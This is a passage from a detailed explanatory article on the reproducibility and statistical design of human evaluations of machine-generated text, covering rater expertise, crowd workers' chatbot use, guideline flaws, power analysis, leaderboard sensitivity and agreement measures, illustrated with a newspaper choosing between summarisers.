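| Filtered, 1 stage | 41 | 84 | 68.6 |

The new raters counted more things as repetitions, so the average CV* is almost 150. But the two sets of counts have a Pearson correlation of 0.99, and both studies found that the one-stage versions repeat themselves far more than the others.

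CV* also exaggerates differences between small counts. If one of two studies finds no repetitions, CV* is 199.4 whether the other finds one or a thousand. If the newspaper found one false summary in 100 and a second study found two, CV* would be about 66, although both results show that errors are rare.

The other very poor result came from counting facts in game summaries that contradict the data. Human-written summaries averaged 0.07 such facts in the original evaluation, and 1.5 and 0.7 in the repetitions. When the same raters counted facts that the data supported, CV* was only 11.9. Supported facts were much more common, so a few disputed cases had less effect on the total. Counting may therefore be less of a problem than counting something rare that people define differently.

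Belz and colleagues also suspect that demanding judgments are less reproducible than simple ones. Checks of scientific facts reproduced poorly, while choices of the clearer text often reproduced well. This is plausible, but a criterion's name is a poor guide to how hard it is to judge. In three of the experiments, raters judged whether a text kept its meaning. The CV* was about 4 in one, about 6 in another, and almost 30 in the third, by Reif and colleagues. The two more reproducible experiments used relative rating, but they also had well over 100 raters in each repetition, and at least one of them contained many easy cases.

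Some earlier patterns have not held in later experiments. In ReproGen, which ran in 2021 and 2022 before ReproNLP replaced it, evaluations tended to be less reproducible if raters judged only a text's content or had to compare the text with the input. But the experiments by Bai and colleagues and by Hosking and Lapata have both properties and are among the most reproducible since then. With so few experiments and so many properties, some patterns will appear by chance.

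A better test would change one property at a time, for instance by having 5 and then 50 people answer the same question about the same texts, as ReproHum originally planned. Eight of the 26 evaluations in the table still had only one repetition in 2025. Belz and colleagues said they would release their data for further analysis, but no final analysis of the whole project seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

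### Do automatic scores repeat any better?

Automatic scores usually repeat better, but less exactly than one might expect from a computer. In *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques*, Lorandi and Belz (2024) reran an evaluation of systems that write text with a chosen topic or tone. With the original models and most of the code, they generated new texts and scored them using programs that measured, for example, how often the text had the intended tone.

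Most of the scores changed slightly. The average CV* was 1.2 for systems that controlled one property of the text and 1.4 for those that controlled several. All 31 comparisons between systems had the same result as before. A CV* this low would be close to the lowest recorded for a human evaluation, but Belz sets a stricter standard for automatic scores and calls them good only when their CV* is below about 1.

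Automatic evaluations can also be much less repeatable. Belz compared eight runs of an experiment in which 11 versions of a program graded essays and a formula measured how accurate the grades were. The average CV* was 11, and only 66% of pairs kept their order. In four runs that used the same test data and the same starting point for random choices, CV* was 8.7 and 71% of pairs kept their order. In four runs that differed in both, the figures were 14.9 and 56%.

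These results don't allow a fair comparison of human and automatic evaluation, because different things changed. In the ReproHum repetitions, new people judged the same texts. In the automatic ones, researchers ran the systems again, so the output could change. Running the same version of ROUGE twice on the same summaries and references would give identical scores, including any errors.

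## How do the raters, the instructions and the criterion change the result?

When a repeated experiment gives a different result, the cause is often hard to find because several things changed at once. When Onderková and colleagues repeated Reif and colleagues' experiment on rewritten sentences, the average score fell from 84 to 63. The drop may have come from replacing professionals with crowd workers who had no practice session, but the researchers couldn't rule out that people now expect more of AI than they did in 2021. Experiments that change only one or two things give clearer answers.

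### What raters know about machine-written text

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, tested whether untrained readers could tell human-written text from machine-generated text. They gave 780 people on Mechanical Turk five stories, news articles or recipes each, some written by people and some by either GPT-2 or the newer GPT-3. The readers were right 57.9% of the time when the model was GPT-2 and 49.9% when it was GPT-3, compared with 50% for random guessing. Yet they chose "definitely" human or "definitely" machine for about half of the texts.

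The researchers analysed 150 of the readers' explanations for the GPT-3 texts. Comments about form, such as grammar and style, were almost twice as common as comments about content. Some readers took correct writing as a sign of a human author because they thought machines had terrible grammar, while others took it as a sign of a machine. Agreement between readers was close to zero.

Clark and colleagues then gave 1,170 new people one of three short trainings before the same task. Accuracy was 52% after written advice, 53% after comparing pairs of human and machine texts, and 55% after three practice texts with the answers explained. Only the practice texts made a statistically significant difference. They also raised the share of comments about content from 25% to 50%, so readers were paying attention to more useful features of the text but not getting many more answers right.

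Long experience helps far more than a few examples. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, ran a similar test with articles by GPT-4o. Four people who rarely or never used language models for writing identified 57% of the machine articles but also mislabelled 52% of the human ones as machine-written, and their average confidence was 4 out of 5. Five people who often used such models for writing identified 93% of the machine articles and mislabelled 4% of the human ones. This second group then judged 240 more articles, including some by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro and some that a model had altered to avoid detection. The majority vote of the five was wrong on one article out of all 300.

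Nine raters are too few to estimate how common this skill is, and newer models may be harder to recognise. One of the five experts caught at least 87% of the articles by the earlier models, but only 17% of those by o1-pro and none that o1-pro had written to sound more human, a drop hidden by the majority vote. Still, the study changes how we should read the 2021 result, because GPT-3's texts may have contained plenty of clues that those readers didn't know how to use.

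Beliefs about machines could affect both how raters recognize a machine's style and how they judge quality, though these are different skills. If a rater for the newspaper believes that only people write smoothly, the rater may mark a smooth summary as accurate without checking it.

### Crowd workers and English teachers

In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) tested whether raters could see that one set of stories was worse than another. They used 200 short stories by people and 200 by GPT-2, written from the same prompts. Three raters scored each story from 1 to 5. Some groups of crowd workers saw one story at a time, and another group saw the human and machine stories side by side. Three English teachers also rated all 400 stories, one at a time.

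Each cell gives the average for human stories, then for GPT-2. The ranges in the first row come from running the same task with human stories on three different days.

| | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, one story at a time | 3.86–4.00 / 3.94 | 3.92–4.11 / 3.82 | 3.46–3.71 / 3.44 |
| Workers, side by side | 3.83 / 3.82 | 3.83 / 3.39 | 3.49 / 2.70 |
| Teachers, one story at a time | 4.50 / 4.56 | 4.38 / 3.73 | 3.82 / 2.54 |

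When workers saw one story at a time, the result could depend on the day the ratings were collected. Ratings from the first two days put GPT-2's stories clearly below the human ones for relevance, but ratings from the third day put them practically level. The workers all came from English-speaking countries and had good records on the platform, so these usual filters didn't prevent the variation.

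Raters distinguished human stories from GPT-2's much better when they saw them side by side. The human stories got about the same relevance scores as before, while GPT-2's average fell by 0.74. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that people who see only incoherent stories become more generous. So if a newspaper tests each new summariser with a new group of raters, each group may set its own standard.

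The teachers saw the difference without a side-by-side display. But they had already rated all 200 human stories a week before they saw the machine ones, while each group of workers was new. Part of the teachers' advantage may have come from having good stories to compare with, rather than from their profession. They said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, and most workers rated only one or two.

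Some workers also read too fast. One typically took 13 seconds to read a story of up to 150 words and give four scores. When the researchers removed everyone who typically took less than 40 seconds, they lost 42% of the ratings on average. On the second day, this raised the coherence score from 3.92 to 4.33, which is more than the gap between many published systems. The teachers did not cost much more than the workers, at $187.50 for 200 stories compared with $144.

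### Two groups that agree only among themselves

Narayanan (2026) shows in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* that low agreement does not always mean the raters are bad. The paper uses SummEval, which Fabbri and colleagues released in 2021. SummEval contains 1,600 summaries, one from each of 16 systems for each of 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowd workers rated every summary on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance.

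The crowd workers agreed with each other quite well: one worker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four. But the crowd's average scores were almost unrelated to the experts', with correlations between 0.01 and 0.07. The system that wrote a summary explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores, depending on the criterion, and about 1% of the variation in the crowd's, which is what chance would produce. The crowd's scores depended more on the article.

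If the newspaper hired a crowd like this one, it would find A and B about equal even if A were much better, and the agreement figure would look fine. The newspaper could also draw the wrong conclusion about an automatic judge. Narayanan tested a language model whose scores correlated on average at 0.55 with the experts' and 0.04 with the crowd's.

It isn't clear from the data why the groups differ. Both had the same instructions, but only the experts worked in two rounds, and in the second they could see each other's first scores. In the first round, the experts agreed with each other less than the crowd workers did (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 against 0.49). After the second, their alpha rose to 0.71. A simple mistake could also explain the pattern. If someone had attached the crowd's scores to the wrong summaries of the right articles, the workers would still agree with each other and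 the systems would still look the same. Narayanan claims only that one group can't stand in for the other, not that either is right.

### Raters who ask a chatbot

Crowd workers hired for their own judgments may use a chatbot instead. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a program to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from older human ones, and estimated that workers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of the 46 summaries. A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, estimated a rate of about a third among 168 people on Prolific.

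Summarising is slow for people and easy for a chatbot, so workers had a strong incentive to cheat on these tasks. Across all kinds of research, the rate seems to be much lower. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched chat histories shared by 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT every week with 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, it had contributed to only 1% of their submissions, and the rate had not risen over time. 21 workers accounted for 64% of the cases.

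The true rate could be higher, because most of these workers also used other chatbots, whose histories the researchers didn't have. It could also be lower, because people who use ChatGPT every week probably cheat with it more than others. About half of the cases involved ratings, choices or exact answers, so human evaluations that require no writing are also at risk.

The platform used to recruit raters matters too. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short survey about drones in the summer of 2025 and looked for signs of chatbot use, such as repeated copying and pasting. They suspected 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 84% of 49 people on Mechanical Turk. If the newspaper divides its 600 ratings equally among 60 people, a rate of 1% means there is a 45% chance that at least one of them uses a chatbot, but one person's 10 ratings would hardly change the result. At 84%,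 about 50 of the 60 raters would have used a chatbot. This would be especially misleading if the newspaper wanted to check an LLM judge, since the judge might agree with the raters mainly because they had asked a similar model.

Researchers have tried several countermeasures:

- **Asking people not to use AI.** Xu and Malkin suspected nobody out of 50 on Prolific after such a request, compared with four out of 50 without it, although so small a difference could be chance.
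- **Making it harder.** In an experiment with 720 people, Veselovsky and colleagues cut estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9% by combining a direct request with showing the text as an image.
- **Blocking copy and paste.** When Xu and Malkin did this on Mechanical Turk, suspected use fell to roughly 28%, but 29% of the responses were useless. One person answered "traffic jam" to a question about data policies.
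- **Checking the person's record.** Sehgal and colleagues recommend combining warning signs across studies. Without the 21 heaviest users, the rate in their data would have been 0.4%.

Detection software misses some AI use. Prolific's detector examines only open-ended answers, and researchers approved 99.6% of the submissions in which Sehgal and colleagues found that participants had used ChatGPT. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* that detectors easily caught simple uses of AI but did little better than chance when an AI agent kept up a consistent persona throughout a survey. Video tests may be better at keeping such agents out. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study in which 98% of Prolific participants passed one, compared with 17% of AI agents. But a person could still watch the video and then ask a chatbot for the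 ratings.

### Instructions that leave raters guessing

Careful, honest raters can still give different answers if the instructions are unclear. Ruan, Wang and Wan (2024), in *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines*, collected 227 sets of instructions from conference papers published between 2020 and 2022. Trained students found at least one flaw in 175 of them (77%), most often an undefined task or an unclear rating scale.

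Suppose the newspaper wrote: "You will see an editor's summary, then two by machines. Rate their quality from 1 to 5 in Doccano." These instructions contain five of the eight types of flaw that Ruan and colleagues describe. They reveal which summary a person wrote, which may bias raters in its favour. They don't define quality or explain what the numbers mean. They assume that raters know Doccano, a program for labelling texts. They give no rule for awkward cases, such as a statement that is true but isn't in the article.

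The 77% figure measures how common flaws are, not how much they matter. A missing explanation of Doccano may delay raters by a few minutes, while an undefined criterion can change which system wins. Ruan and colleagues also examined only published instructions, and about 70% of the papers with human evaluations in their search had published none.

Even questions that seem obvious need rules. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) borrows the example "Is there a dog in this image?" Raters could reasonably ask whether a toy dog counts, or a wolf, or a dog that is only half visible. The researchers who came up with the example suggest that one group of workers first look for ambiguous cases, and that others then label some of these as examples for the instructions before the main labelling begins. The newspaper could do the same with 20 summaries before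 it pays for 600 ratings.

When Dinkar and colleagues repeated a comparison of fluency, they changed the wording, asked a wider range of people, and asked the same people at different times. They concluded that the task might be quite ambiguous and that the original study had collected too few ratings.

The order of the texts also affects the ratings, because raters tend to judge later texts by the first one they see. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend shuffling the order of the tasks and the position of each system within a task. If system A's summary is always on the left, raters may come to recognise it, and their first impression of A will affect all their later choices.

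### The same texts under different criteria

Even with the same raters, texts and scale, the choice of criterion can determine whether human and machine text receive different ratings. The teachers in Karpinska and colleagues' study rated human stories 1.28 points higher than GPT-2's for relevance and 0.65 higher for coherence, but they rated GPT-2's stories 0.06 higher for grammar. Researchers who had asked only about grammar could have reported that GPT-2 wrote as well as people.

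Raters also don't always judge the criterion they were given. A general impression can influence their judgments of particular qualities, which psychologists call the halo effect. Elangovan and colleagues review evidence that people are more likely to believe statements that are easy to read, so a well-written summary can get a high score for accuracy. Of the 19 papers on language models they sampled from leading medical journals, nine measured factual correctness or completeness with opinion-based rating scales. A doctor who rates an answer's correctness from 1 to 5 without checking each fact may partly be rating how well it is written.

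Crowd workers seem more prone than experts to give similar scores on different criteria, though the difference isn't large. In Narayanan's data, scores on different criteria correlated at 0.54 on average among the crowd and 0.44 among the experts. Some correlation is natural, since good writers often do several things well. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) also compares expert and crowd ratings on these four criteria, and concludes that the crowd didn't separate them. The survey *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* cites earlier work in which crowd workers judged most qualities of a summary acceptably but had great difficulty judging usefulness and repetition.

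Even an expert's opinion may be a poor measure of usefulness. Elangovan and colleagues describe an old experiment in which people preferred a two-level menu, although they worked faster and made fewer errors with a single level. Similarly, an editor might like a tool's draft emails but take longer to correct them than to write new ones, which only a task-based evaluation would reveal.

Elangovan and colleagues also warn that middle ratings are less stable than extreme ones. In one study they cite, 65% of people changed at least some of their ratings when asked again after a short time. A criterion on which most summaries score a 3 is therefore likely to give noisier results than one that separates excellent summaries from terrible ones.

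### Is disagreement an error?

So far, disagreement has mostly looked like a fault, and there is good evidence that researchers can remove much of it. Karpinska and colleagues brought two of the teachers together to discuss 60 stories on which they had disagreed strongly. The teachers first rated the stories again without seeing their earlier scores. In about 20% of cases, one of them now disagreed with their own first rating and attributed it to a lapse. Other disagreements arose because one teacher lacked some background knowledge. After discussion, they agreed on 80% of the stories still in dispute. Elangovan and colleagues likewise treat low agreement as a possible sign of bad design, and recommend revising the instructions until experts working independently agree reasonably well.

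Other researchers argue that people can disagree without anyone being wrong, and that averaging their answers therefore loses information. This view is called perspectivism, a term that appears in the title of a 2024 paper by Fleisig and colleagues, "The perspectivist paradigm shift", which Dhar and colleagues cite. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) supports the view by citing Aroyo and Welty, who argued in 2015 that disagreement can reflect real differences in interpretation, and Davani and colleagues, who showed in 2022 that a majority vote can erase differences between raters. It extends the argument to experts, who don't necessarily share one standard either.

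The text itself causes some of the disagreement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares crowd workers' labels for 280 texts, half of which had divided a group of language models. The chance that two randomly picked labels for a text differed was 0.38 for the texts that divided the models and 0.24 for the others. If carelessness were the only cause, the workers should have disagreed about equally on both. But a text can be hard to understand and still have one correct label, so ambiguity doesn't prove that the disagreement is legitimate.

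Discussion can't settle the dispute, because people may agree out of politeness or because one of them is more confident. In the teachers' argument about slang, one gave a story a low score for grammar because its slang broke the rules, and the other gave it a high score because the slang suited the prompt. A clearer instruction would make them agree, but its writer would have to decide which teacher was right.

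Suppose the newspaper asks 40 people which summary of a report on interest rates is more useful: A's, which is short and plain, or B's, which is full of figures. Half of them regularly read financial news. The vote is 20 to 20, which could come about in two very different ways:

| | Financial readers who choose B | Other readers who choose B | Total for B | Expected to switch if asked again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
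| Everyone guesses | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 20 of 40 | About 20 |
| Readers have different needs | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 20 of 40 | Few |

The average and the agreement are the same in both cases, with 49% of all possible pairs of raters making the same choice. The newspaper can tell the cases apart by asking everyone again a week later and by comparing the two groups. It should choose the groups in advance, because if it compares people by age, income, region and twenty other things, it will probably find some difference by chance.

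A disagreement isn't necessarily legitimate just because raters repeat their answers. If the question were whether B's summary gives the correct interest rate, the answer would be in the article, and a rater who got it wrong twice would still be wrong. So the newspaper should also show raters the relevant passage and explain the criterion. If they then change their minds, they lacked information or the question was vague. If financial readers still want figures and the others still don't, the disagreement is legitimate.

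The two explanations lead to different plans for a second study. If people were guessing, the newspaper should improve the question, remove careless raters and collect more answers. If readers have different needs, the second study has to recruit the same mix of people or report each group separately. With 30 financial readers and 10 others, for instance, we would expect 28 of 40 people (70%) to choose B. The result would seem to have changed from a tie to a clear win, although nobody had made a mistake and the results within each group, 90% and 10%, were the same as before.

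Separate results are also more useful. If a fifth of the newspaper's own readers follow financial news, about 26% of all its readers would prefer B, so the newspaper could choose A, or use B only in the business section. But it can do this only if it keeps a record of each person's answers and group. Pooled answers can also make an LLM judge look better than it is. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports that when human raters disagree with each other, comparing LLM judges with pooled labels often makes the judges seem to match or surpass the humans.

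## How many raters and texts does a trustworthy comparison need?

Even with careful raters and clear instructions, the newspaper can pick the wrong system if it asks too few people about too few texts. In the papers that Mei and colleagues read in full, the medians were three raters and 170 texts, though some studies used as few as 10 texts and one used 23,040. None of the papers reported a power analysis to justify its numbers.

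### What 170 comparisons can detect

Suppose 170 people each compare one pair of summaries, and readers in general prefer system A to system B 55% of the time. If the systems were equally good, A's win rate would still vary by chance from study to study, with a standard error (the typical size of that variation) of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 170) = 0.038. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 7.5 percentage points, so the difference is significant only if A wins at least 57.5% of the comparisons. With a true rate of 55%, this happens about one time in four.

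That probability is the study's statistical power, the chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, and the number of comparisons this takes is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / (true win rate − 0.5)²

The number of comparisons, *n*, is about 195 for a win rate of 60%, about 780 for 55% and about 4,900 for 52%. Halving the lead over 50% quadruples *n*.

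Low power also makes significant results misleading. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) explain in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that underpowered studies tend to exaggerate the differences they find and sometimes get the direction wrong. In the example, A's true lead over 50% is 5 points, but a win for A is significant only if the observed lead is at least 7.5 points. The average significant win would put A at about 60%, a lead twice as large as the true one. If researchers publish only significant results, readers will think A is much better than it is.

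Lee (2026) stresses in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* that a non-significant result doesn't show that the systems are equal. Suppose the newspaper would treat any win rate between 45% and 55% as a tie. To show that the true rate lies in that range, it needs a margin of error below 5 points. That takes at least 385 comparisons, even if the result is exactly 50–50, so the newspaper can't show a tie with 170.

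Lee suggests running a pilot of 30 to 100 comparisons to estimate the win rate, then calculating the number needed for 90% power. In Lee's example, A wins 56% of 50 comparisons, so the full study needs about 731. But a pilot of 50 has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the true rate could be from 42% to 70%. The newspaper would be safer deciding what size of difference would change its choice and planning for that.

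### More texts can't replace more raters

If three raters each judge all 170 pairs, the newspaper has 510 judgments. These aren't independent, because each rater's taste affects 170 of them. If they were, the power would rise from about 25% to about 62%.

Suppose the raters score summaries from 1 to 5, and each rater scores both systems' summaries of an article. One rater might on average favour A by half a point and another might favour B slightly. If *R* people do equal shares of the work, the standard error of the average gap between A and B is

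SE = √(*σ*²(rater)/*R* + *σ*²(text)/*N* + *σ*²(residual)/*J*)

*N* is the number of articles and *J* is the number of times a rater scored a pair. The first *σ* is the standard deviation of raters' preferences for one system over the other. The second measures how much the true gap between the systems varies from article to article, since A may be better at sport and B at politics. The third covers all other variation, such as that caused by lapses of attention.

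Adding articles reduces the second and third terms but not the first. If raters' preferences have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, three raters leave a standard error of at least 0.3/√3 = 0.17 points, however many articles they read. That is almost as large as the newspaper's 0.2-point gap between A and B.

The table uses 0.3 for raters, 0.5 for texts and 1.2 for the residual. These numbers are illustrative but similar to what Card and colleagues estimated from real ratings. The last column is the approximate chance of detecting a true gap of 0.2 points.

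| Design | Scores collected | Standard error | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 raters, each reading the same 100 articles | 600 | 0.19 | 18% |
| 3 raters, each reading the same 1,000 articles | 6,000 | 0.18 | 21% |
| 10 raters, each reading the same 100 articles | 2,000 | 0.11 | 42% |
| 60 raters, each reading 5 of 100 articles | 600 | 0.09 | 57% |
| 120 raters, each reading 5 of 200 articles | 1,200 | 0.07 | 85% |

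Ten times as many articles barely help the three raters, while dividing the original 600 scores among 60 people triples the power. The number of ratings per summary is still three, so a paper that reports only "three ratings per text" leaves out the figure that matters most here. (The power for three raters is really lower still, because three people are too few to estimate how much raters differ.)

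Using more raters has drawbacks. Raters need time to settle on a standard, as the English teachers did, and five articles may be too few for that, which would increase the residual term. A practice session helps, but the newspaper has to pay for 60 sessions instead of three.

The rater term also depends on whom the result is meant to describe. If the newspaper only wants to please its own three editors, and all three take part, their preferences are what it wants to measure, so the first term disappears and the standard error falls to 0.085. That figure is too small for a claim about readers in general. If a researcher averages the three scores for each summary and runs an ordinary test across the 100 articles, the test leaves out differences between raters. With the numbers above, it would give a "significant" difference between two equally good systems about 39% of the time, instead of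 the intended 5%.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, used real data to test the effect of ignoring which rater gave each rating. In one dataset, 123 people had judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. The researchers repeatedly sampled from it to simulate comparing a good model with a slightly worse one. With 5,000 ratings and accuracy as the measure, the p-value (how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large) was 0.019 when they ignored the raters' identities and 0.045 when they accounted for them.

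In a second collection, the same people had rated batches of 20 social media comments. Accounting for the batches raised the smallest sufficient number of ratings from 500 to 2,500 for four of the eight measures. The researchers tried only a few numbers of ratings, so the true increase could be smaller or larger.

The best number of ratings per text varied. To match the full range of people's opinions on the chatbot conversations, 40 to 100 ratings per conversation worked best. For several measures on the social media comments, one rating per comment was enough. These were judgments of safety and offensiveness, which people may disagree about more than whether a summary is accurate.

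Evidence from computer speech also suggests that three raters are far too few for a general ranking. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) had people compare systems that read text aloud in Indian languages, and checked how closely rankings from smaller samples matched the full one. Rankings became stable with 100 to 200 raters. With 200 raters and enough sentences, adding more sentences made the scores more precise but hardly changed the order.

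Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019), in *Metrology for AI*, compare human ratings to a measuring instrument. Engineers know the smallest difference their tools can detect, but AI researchers seldom report this for their raters. The newspaper could report it for its study with 60 raters. A true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors for 80% power, so the study can reliably detect a gap of about 0.26 points. Readers would then know that a reported gap of 0.1 points means little.

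### How underpowered are published studies?

Card and colleagues examined rating experiments from EMNLP 2019 and found 117 comparisons between a new system and the best older one. In 69% of the experiments, raters judged 100 texts or fewer, and the most common design had three ratings per text. To estimate the power of such designs, they measured how much ratings varied across raters and texts in several large datasets, then simulated experiments with the same variation and counted how many detected the difference.

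They converted all scores to a scale from 0 to 1. In the high-variance setting, which was typical of most of their data, three raters and 100 texts were enough only if the systems differed by at least 0.2. That is 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or four times the newspaper's gap. In the low-variance setting, detecting a difference of 0.05, the same as the newspaper's gap, took ten or more ratings per text.

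Most of the first result comes from the rater term. Raters' preferences in that setting had a standard deviation of 0.11, so with three raters the standard error is at least 0.064. Multiplying by 2.8 gives 0.18, before counting any variation between texts.

The simulations assumed that every rater judges every text. Studies that divide the texts among many people could do better, as the newspaper's would. Card and colleagues also checked whether smaller studies reported larger differences, which would suggest that researchers publish only their successes. They found a slight tendency in that direction, but it could easily be due to chance.

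Comparing systems probably gets harder as they improve. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* notes that good systems differ less often and in subtler ways, so raters have to make more judgments to tell them apart. It also cites a survey in which only 23% of NLG papers reported a statistical analysis of their results.

### A ranking that two votes can change

Very large samples don't always settle a ranking either. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors enter a request, see answers from two language models and vote for the better one. Its scores come from the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same formula as the reward models in RLHF.

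Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model. Trying every set would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential ones and recalculated all the scores. The recalculation makes the changes they report certain, though smaller sets might exist.

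| Collection | Who judged | Votes removed to change the top model | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In the two decisive Chatbot Arena votes, one version of GPT-4 lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing those votes moved that version from second place to first, ahead of another version of GPT-4. Such upsets have a large effect because unlikely results change the scores more. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a loss lowers its score about 19 times as much as a win raises it.

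This is a worst case, because Huang and colleagues chose the two votes that mattered most. Removing two votes at random would almost certainly not change the ranking. The result mainly shows that the two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied, so it matters little which came first.

MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions with expert raters, was much more stable. Huang and colleagues suggest that its questions and raters may be the reason. But it included only six models, and the gap between the top two may have been larger. Lee also argues that selected questions like these make differences easier to detect, but in Lee's table the typical lead was slightly smaller on MT-bench than on Chatbot Arena.

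Near-ties between models are fairly common. Among pairs of models with at least 200 votes on Chatbot Arena, Lee found that 17.6% had a win rate within 10 points of 50%. On a similar site, the share for code was 41%. Detecting even a 60% win rate with 90% power takes about 263 votes. These figures exclude votes for a tie, so they are optimistic.

### What agreement between raters can and can't show

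Many researchers report inter-rater agreement as evidence that their results are reliable, but most of the agreement they report is too low by the usual standards. *Agreement is overrated* (Amidei, Piwek and Willis, 2019) reviewed 135 NLG papers from 2008 to 2018. Only 24 reported agreement, and most of the values were below 0.67, the cutoff for discarding data in one well-known guideline.

However, raters who seldom give the same score can still agree about which texts are better. Suppose one of the newspaper's raters gives three summaries 2, 3 and 4, and another gives them 3, 4 and 5. They never give the same score, so kappa can't be above zero, but they rank the summaries in the same order. If both raters score both systems, the second rater's generosity cancels out when the newspaper subtracts B's average from A's.

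Amidei and colleagues found something similar in a collection of 5,822 image descriptions, which three experts had scored from 1 to 4. Kappa was 0.52, but a correlation measure called gamma was 0.98. Gamma is calculated only from pairs of descriptions that neither expert scored as equal, and 0.98 means that the experts put about 99% of those pairs in the same order. When the experts disagreed, the second consistently scored higher than the first, and the third higher still. Because gamma leaves out ties, it tends to be higher than other correlations, so 0.98 somewhat overstates the experts' agreement.

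The paper recommends reporting both kinds of measure. Which one matters more depends on the decision. A newspaper choosing between A and B needs raters who rank summaries in the same order. If it wants to publish every summary that scores at least 4, a generous rater will let more bad ones through, even if that rater's scores correlate highly with other raters' scores.

Averages can also be stable when individual scores are mostly noise. If *ρ* is the correlation between two raters' scores, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over *k* raters:

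reliability = *kρ* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

*PainterBench* (2026) applies this formula to a collection of drawings that people had rated for creativity. Two raters' scores correlated at 0.39, but the average of eight raters' scores has a reliability of 0.84, and with three raters it would be 0.66. The formula assumes that raters' errors are independent, so it doesn't account for biases they share.

For the same reason, high agreement doesn't make a result correct. If the newspaper's raters don't open the articles, adding more raters who don't open them either would only make the wrong answer more precise.

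Comparing two different groups is a better check because it can reveal differences that neither group's own kappa would show. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* (2023) describes a version of kappa that compares raters from one group with raters from another, such as crowd workers with experts. To allow for noise within each group, researchers divide the result by √(kappa of the first group × kappa of the second). If both groups have a kappa of 0.6 and the kappa between them is 0.3, the adjusted figure is 0.5. Even with very many raters in each group, the two groups' average ratings would correlate at only about 0.5, so the groups are partly judging different things.

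Agreement also depends on which systems the researchers compare. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), raters agreed more when the comparison included only the most distinct systems. A newspaper comparing two nearly equal summarisers should therefore expect low agreement, even from excellent raters.

### Is the step from 2 to 3 as large as the step from 4 to 5?

Averaging scores treats all steps on the scale as equal. Suppose half of A's summaries get a 5 and half get a 2, while 40% of B's get a 4 and 60% get a 3. A averages 3.5 and B 3.4, so A seems better. But if 2 means "misleading" and 3 means "acceptable", the step between them may matter twice as much as the others. Relabelling the five points as 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 reverses the result, with the same ratings now averaging 4.0 for A and 4.4 for B.

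Scores on such a scale are ordinal, which means that their order is known but the distances between them are not. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, recommend analysing them with an ordinal mixed-effects model. The "mixed-effects" part, which Card and colleagues also recommend, splits each score into several sources:

score = overall average + system + rater's strictness + rater's preference for the system + text's quality + how well the system handles the text + residual

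The researcher wants to know the difference between systems. The statistical model treats the raters and texts as samples from larger groups and estimates how much they vary, so the uncertainty in the estimated difference includes the rater and text terms from the earlier formula.

The ordinal version assumes that raters form an impression on a continuous scale and then choose a score according to a series of cut-off points. If *q* is the expected impression, from the same sources as above except the residual, and *τ* stands for the cut-offs, the chance of score *i* is

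P(score = *i*) = Φ(*τᵢ* − *q*) − Φ(*τᵢ*₋₁ − *q*)

where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below *x*. The model estimates the cut-offs from the data, so they needn't be evenly spaced. For example, suppose an impression below −1.5 leads to a 1 and one above 1.2 leads to a 5. A system with *q* = 0 gets a 1 about 7% of the time and a 5 about 12% of the time. Raising *q* to 0.3 changes these to about 4% and 18%.

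Howcroft and Rieser simulated experiments with 50, 100 or 500 texts and 3 or 10 ratings for each. The ordinal model always detected more of the real differences than the linear one, especially when the differences were small and the ratings noisy. With 50 texts, the ordinal model had about as much power as the linear model with 100. If that holds for real ratings, the newspaper could halve its costs by switching to the ordinal model.

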